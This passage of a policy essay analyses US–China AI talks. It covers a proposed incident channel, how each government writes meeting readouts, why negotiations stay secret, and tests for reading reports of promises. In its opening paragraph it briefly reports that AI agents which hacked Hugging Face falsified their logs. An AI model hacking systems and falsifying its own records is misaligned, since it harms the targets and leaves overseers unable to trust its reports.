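The hardest part comes after noon, when China could reasonably suspect that an intelligence agency had staged the attack and was calling it an accident. The agent's own records might not disprove this, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face falsified their logs. Records that the data centre kept separately would be more convincing, but the company might not want to give a foreign government details of its systems. The unofficial group that met in Thailand ran into the same problem when it considered a hypothetical accident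 with an AI weapon.

If the agent belonged to the American military and hit the bank by mistake, Washington could not explain the accident without admitting to a secret operation. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other mechanisms. That keeps the channel simple, but it may leave the two countries without a technical line in the case most likely to lead to a conflict.

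### Where the analogies are weakest

During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and test sites, so a president could order a halt to nuclear tests and know that the order would reach everyone who had a bomb. Private companies build most advanced AI, and, as Edelman told Brookings, no state has a monopoly on it. An AI agreement therefore has to reach companies, their customers and anyone who has downloaded an open model. The 2015 commitment is a better guide to this problem, because FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all the groups the firm was watching.

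AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. The ABM Treaty came eight years after the scientists' 1964 meetings, and the weapons they had discussed were still recognisably the same. Mythos changed the American government's position on AI talks within weeks. A list of reportable incidents could be out of date within a year, so officials would have to revise it regularly, and each revision would give either side a chance to renegotiate the agreement.

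The older agreements also had units of measurement. The ABM Treaty limited the number of missile defence sites, nuclear test limits were set in kilotons, and FireEye could at least count intrusions. AI has no agreed equivalent. Computing power can be measured, but better methods can make a new model more capable than an older one that used the same amount. Incidents are also hard to count. One government could record the Hugging Face attack as a single incident, while the other counted every agent separately. Unless the two governments first agree on how to count incidents, they will not be able to tell whether incidents have become rarer since the channel opened.

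## Why the content of the talks often remains unclear

The United States and China may already have agreed on what counts as an AI incident. If so, they have kept the agreement private, and outsiders cannot tell whether it exists. Most reports of these talks leave similar uncertainty. There are at least seven possible reasons for it, and each would produce somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
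|---|---|
| Concessions are cheaper in private | One side later acts as if it had made a promise that neither announced |
| Each government writes for its own public | Two fairly clear accounts that stress different things |
| The subject touches secret capabilities | Silence from both sides about weapons and hacking, but detail about other subjects |
| Terms differ between the languages | Gaps that come down to a few words |
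| Unofficial meetings promise anonymity | Published ideas with no names attached |
| Agreement on a heading hides disagreement | The same phrase in both accounts, then a dispute when officials have to apply it |
| Little was said | Vague accounts, no follow-up, and participants who later admit it |

Several of these can be true of one meeting. To judge between them, it helps to know how the official accounts come about.

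### How the two governments write their readouts

In the United States, National Security Council staff prepare the president for calls with foreign leaders and normally write the readouts. Before a call, according to Gallo's *What happens when POTUS calls a foreign leader?*, the staff responsible for the country write a briefing with talking points, other departments review it, and the national security adviser approves it.

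An official who had worked on national security under George W. Bush and Barack Obama told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that staff left sensitive details out of readouts but never made anything up. Readouts have not always met that standard. In November 2019 the White House released a rough transcript of Trump's April call with Volodymyr Zelensky, then Ukraine's president-elect. Ned Price, a former spokesman for Obama's National Security Council, called the discrepancies between it and the original readout "profound".

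Sometimes the United States publishes no readout, so the other government's version is the only official one. In the summer of 2018, the White House stopped publishing summaries of Trump's calls with foreign leaders, according to The Week's *The White House has stopped issuing public summaries of calls with foreign leaders*.

Bell points out in *'Translators and traitors'* (2022) that Chinese Foreign Ministry texts are often edited paraphrases. They may still be close to what Xi said. Jonathan Czin, who attended meetings with Xi as an American official, says in Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that the Chinese side scripts its remarks so heavily that parts of a readout follow them closely. The Americans in the room mostly listen for small departures from the usual lines. A Chinese readout is therefore a fair guide to what Xi planned to say, but probably a less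 reliable guide to how he reacted when an American said something unexpected.

Chinese officials also prepare set phrases, called *tifa*, long in advance. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* concludes that they worked on the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" for months before the May 2026 summit. Afterwards, state media quickly explained how to understand it. According to Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken's meetings in Beijing* (2023), such texts have to serve Chinese citizens, the Chinese bureaucracy, Washington and the rest of the world at the same time.

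The two governments used to coordinate their public accounts of meetings more closely. In the 2026 podcast, Ryan Hass recalls that they issued joint communiqués from 1972 to 1982, then joint statements until about the end of Obama's first term, and after that separate but coordinated fact sheets. He thought the accounts of the May 2026 summit were "just separate". But the nearly identical passages on AI in September suggest that the governments can still coordinate when they want to.

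### What scholars have found by comparing the texts

The best-described case is Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015. Bonnie Glaser and Hannah Hindel compared the two governments' documents in the Jamestown Foundation's *A Tale of Two Documents*. Officials had exchanged drafts before the summit and negotiated the wording on economics and hacking line by line. On most other strategic questions, they did not seek common language and agreed to issue "unilateral but coordinated" statements.

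Almost every line in the main body of the American fact sheet also appeared in the Chinese document, with trivial differences, because the two sides had negotiated that text. The Chinese document added a great deal more, much of it for Chinese readers. It mentioned corruption eight times, compared with once in the American one, at a time when Xi was running an anti-corruption campaign at home. It also reported that the presidents had again agreed to build a "new model" of relations between major countries, which the American fact sheet left out.

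Graham Webster made a similar comparison a year later in *After Obama and Xi meet, their governments tell different stories*. The Chinese list had so many extra topics that he doubted the presidents had discussed them all in a short meeting. He suggested that officials may list a topic to signal that the leaders still support work at lower levels of the bureaucracy. A mention of AI in one government's long list is therefore weak evidence that the presidents talked about it.

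Official English translations can also change the meaning of Chinese texts. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, Sabine Mokry compared passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official translations and found differences in more than half of the documents. Some differences were substantive, meaning that the two versions clearly differed in meaning, and 91 per cent of these changed the intentions that China appeared to signal. The Chinese version was usually more ambitious. In the Chinese version of the report to the 2017 Party Congress, for example, the government intends to speed up the transformation of global governance, but in the English version it has encouraged its evolution. The study did not focus on readouts, so the proportion may be different for them.

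The Chinese version is not always the better record. Bell argues that the English one is written with less concern for the government's image at home and can be closer to the tone of a closed meeting. After Foreign Minister Wang Yi met his Australian counterpart, Penny Wong, in July 2022, the Chinese text used a phrase that can mean Australia "must" do certain things, while the English text used the milder "stick to". Australian newspapers reported "demands", but Wong had described the meeting as a first step towards stabilising relations, which fits the English better.

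Some readers also look for signals in a text's length. The Taipei Times (2022) noted that the Chinese readout of a Biden–Xi phone call in July 2022 had 911 characters, while the one for their meeting that November had more than 2,800, and connected this with better relations. But a summit usually produces a longer text than a phone call, so the difference is weak evidence of better relations.

### Why a concession may be cheaper in private

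*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Robert Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other. At Level II, each must get the result accepted at home, through a vote in parliament or the informal consent of agencies, companies or the army. Putnam calls the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

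Countries without free elections also have a second, domestic level of negotiation. Putnam mentions the special role of Japan's military in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. In China, the security and defence specialists who distrust talks with Washington could have a similar influence, although outsiders don't know how much Xi listens to them.

Publicity tends to shrink a government's win-set, the range of agreements it could get approved at home, because it draws in people who would lose little if the talks failed. Putnam writes that this is one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. But a small win-set can help in bargaining. During the Panama Canal negotiations, American officials repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A government may therefore welcome some publicity while it resists a demand and prefer privacy once it is ready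 to give way.

James Fearon explains in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that a leader who backs down in a public confrontation suffers politically at home. This harm, called an audience cost, grows as the confrontation continues. Public threats are therefore informative, because a bluffing leader would hesitate to risk it.

Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) assumes that the leader who receives a threat, like the one who makes it, has a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but the recipient can give in to it without public humiliation. In Kurizaki's model, a private threat can therefore work as well as a public one, and both sides may avoid a war that neither wanted. He illustrates this with the old dispute over Alaska's border with Canada.

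These models are about crises, and most talks on AI are not. The evidence for audience costs is also mixed. Clear cases are hard to find in crises since 1945, and *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats in International Crises* (2023), a survey experiment, found that Americans judged public threats only slightly more credible than private ones. The models' simpler point, that concessions are more politically damaging when opponents at home are watching, does apply to AI.

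Suppose an American model finds a flaw in software that Chinese banks use, and Washington considers telling Beijing. On an arbitrary scale, Washington loses 2 points by giving up its exclusive knowledge of the flaw. It loses another 3 if the public finds out and members of Congress attack it for helping China. In return, Beijing offers to shut down a criminal gang that has been robbing American banks, which is worth 4 points to Washington.

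- In private, Washington gains 4 − 2 = 2.
- In public, it loses 1, because 4 − 2 − 3 = −1.

So Washington makes the concession only in private. More generally, it would accept a private deal worth more than 2, but a public deal only if it were worth more than 5. Deals worth between 2 and 5 are therefore possible only in secret.

In practice, a secret deal may leak. If the chance of a leak is *p*, the expected gain is 2 − 3*p*, so the deal stops being worthwhile once a leak is more likely than two in three. Secrecy makes a deal easier to offer, but it can also make the other side's offer worth less, because a private promise is easier to break when nobody at home will notice. If Washington thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that Beijing will pursue the gang, the expected return is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is less than Washington gives up by making the concession.

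### How well the explanations fit

The best candidate for a private concession is the American promise of restraint that Sarah Beran suspects followed the Busan summit of October 2025. That December, according to CSIS, the administration paused plans to impose sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks, while officials worried about damaging the trade deal. A private promise would explain the pause, but so would a decision in Washington to protect the deal without having promised anything.

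The Lima agreement partly fits the theory. The two governments negotiated its sentence on nuclear weapons in private for about a year, then published it. Privacy may have helped them reach the agreement, but neither government needed to hide the result.

The theory doesn't fit well with Bessent's claim about Shenzhen. If Xi had accepted a limit on military AI on the condition that it stay secret, Bessent would have broken the agreement by describing it on television a day later. Beijing could have agreed to the announcement, but then it would have had less reason to stay silent itself.

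The two governments' accounts of talks differ in emphasis largely because each writes for its home public. After the presidents' first day of talks in Beijing in May 2026, the White House readout mentioned Chinese investment, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme. The Chinese readout omitted these and included a warning about Taiwan, which the American one did not mention, Semafor reported. Analysts disagree about how much such gaps matter. Gabriel Wildau of the advisory firm Teneo said in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that the inconsistencies on farming, tariffs and rare earths were minor. Patricia Kim of Brookings found it concerning that China had not mentioned rare earths.

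Beijing may have more freedom than Washington to adjust its account of the talks. Martin Sebena, who studies relations between China and the European Union, told Quartz that more topics are off-limits on the Chinese side and that the public cannot hold the government accountable. But writing for a domestic audience does not explain why both governments said so little about the Geneva talks, since a government addressing only its own citizens would have had good reason to claim success.

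Hacking is the clearest example of a subject that involves secret capabilities. After the Beijing summit, Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had responded by talking about American attacks on China. CSIS found no explicit mention of such technology issues in either government's readout. Both sides had secrets to protect, but the exchange was also embarrassing, and that alone would have been reason enough to leave it out.

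The sensitivity of a subject cannot fully explain why the content of the talks remains unclear, because the clearest sentence the two governments have published in them concerns nuclear weapons. That sentence states a principle without revealing what any weapon can do, whereas test results from a frontier model would reveal a good deal about the model's capabilities. If officials do exchange testing methods, they will therefore probably keep the details secret, even if they announce the meeting.

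Differences between English and Chinese explain less than they seem to. In 2016 the White House called the presidents' promises on hacking "commitments", while the Chinese document called them a consensus (共识). Webster rules out a translation error, because the same document uses the Chinese word for commitment (承诺) dozens of times elsewhere, so someone in Beijing had chosen the weaker word. On AI, terms such as *anquan* and "loss of control" do cause confusion, but language explains little about the September lists, whose clauses match almost one for one.

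Anonymity matters mainly in the unofficial dialogues. It is why their papers report what "participants" think and why some Chinese members remain unnamed. The governments, by contrast, can publish anything they both agree to.

There is good evidence that the two governments have agreed on a term without agreeing on its meaning. Both now speak of "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that they define it differently. According to Kim, Xi made it depend on American respect for China's red lines on Taiwan, while the White House added fairness and reciprocity. Czin calls the phrase a trap because China can accuse the United States of undermining strategic stability whenever it sells arms to Taiwan or tightens export controls.

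Vague headings can be useful. China-US Focus points out that the phrase "one-China policy" has for decades let the two governments appear to agree about Taiwan while disagreeing about what the phrase means. But an incident channel needs terms that both governments understand the same way, because otherwise the duty officers would discover the disagreement during an emergency.

Another possibility is that the presidents said little about AI. This was probably true in Beijing, since CSIS took Trump's comments on the flight home to suggest that they had discussed very little about AI beyond shared safety standards. The dialogue still began in September, so the leaders' limited discussion does not show that their officials have nothing to discuss. Katagiri and Min, who study private diplomacy, argue that talks which begin at the top are less private and invite public posturing, unless lower officials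 have already worked out the issues. If they are right, the presidents' meetings are unlikely to provide much detail on AI.

### When secrecy and emptiness look the same

How much an observer can infer from silence depends on how likely the governments would be to announce an agreement. An observer might think there is an even chance that officials reached a real agreement, and then hear nothing. If the governments would hide such an agreement nine times out of ten, the chance falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent. If they would announce it nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

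Both governments would probably want credit for opening the incident channel, so they would be likely to announce it. They would be less likely to announce an exchange of methods for testing whether a model can hack, so their silence about one since the Shenzhen summit is almost no evidence of whether it took place.

The public record of the Shenzhen understanding contains one American description and no Chinese text. That would be the case whether the understanding was a rule that Beijing prefers not to publish or only a brief polite agreement, so the public evidence cannot show which it was.

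In several decades, archives may clarify some of what was said, but perhaps not all of it. *Minutes of History* (Gibson 2022) compares secret recordings of four National Security Council meetings under Presidents Kennedy and Nixon with notes taken in the room, and stresses how hard it is to write down a lively conversation as it happens. A future historian with the American minutes from Shenzhen would still be reading one person's notes, taken partly through an interpreter.

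### The case against secrecy

The simplest objection is that citizens cannot judge an agreement they have never seen. The limit Bessent described would affect how American forces fight, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as noted in TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. If a commander ignored the limit, a member of Congress would have no text to cite. The same problem arose in a harmless form when the White House announced that Xi had agreed to the term "super intelligence" and no outsider could check.

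Private understandings also depend on the people who remember them. The plan for a second round of AI talks, for example, lapsed after Sullivan's team left office. If the plan had been published, the new administration could still have dropped it, but it would have had to explain why.

Secrecy can also make promises less reliable. A leader may be unable to keep a promise because people at home refuse to go along, which Putnam calls involuntary defection to distinguish it from deliberately breaking a promise. This could happen to an agreement that Congress or China's security agencies learn about late. According to a Tufts University report on an event about secret negotiations, the public can also feel blindsided if the secrecy lasts too long, and secret talks invite strategic leaks, which may be false.

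Defenders of secrecy reply that publicity can end talks. Putnam's example is the American attempt in the 1980s to trade arms to Iran for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. However, many Americans thought their government should never have offered the weapons, so the collapse could equally count as a success for accountability. Putnam contrasts this with President Woodrow Wilson, who toured the United States in 1919 to build public support for the Versailles Treaty and still failed to get it ratified.

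Governments can negotiate in private and publish the result, as they did in Lima. For the incident channel, they could define an incident publicly and name the agency in charge, while keeping the telephone numbers and technical procedures secret. This would reveal very little sensitive information and let companies and legislators know what to expect.

### How to read a report of a meeting

Four features of a report are worth looking for:

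- Wording that appears in both governments' texts. It is best to check the Chinese original too. Mokry found that free translation software picked up about 95 per cent or more of the substantive differences from the official English versions.
- A named person or agency on each side. Someone then has to prepare the next step, and reporters know whom to ask when it does not happen.
- A date. "At an appropriate time" can never be late, whereas "in November" can.
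- A later action, such as a meeting, a published procedure or a change in behaviour. This is the best evidence, though it may take months to appear.

The table applies these tests to promises made in the talks since 2023.

| Promise | In both texts | Named lead | Date | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks (Woodside, November 2023) | Yes | No | No | Talks in Geneva six months later |
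| Call between theatre commanders (August 2024) | Yes | The commanders | None known | The call took place before the Lima summit |
| Second round of AI talks (August 2024) | No, only China's | No | No | None |
| Human control over nuclear decisions (Lima, November 2024) | Yes | No | No | None known |
| AI dialogue (Beijing, May 2026) | No, only China's | No | No | Talks in New York in September |
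| Next exchange on AI (Washington, September 2026) | Yes | No | November | The presidents met; no separate session known |
| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Yes | No | No | None known |
| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | No, only Bessent's remarks | No | No | None known |

The two promises of August 2024 are the most useful to compare because they came from the same meeting, and the governments kept only the one that both had confirmed. But the dialogue announced in May 2026 looked as weak as the promise they didn't keep and still led to talks, so a promise that fails these tests may only be at an early stage.
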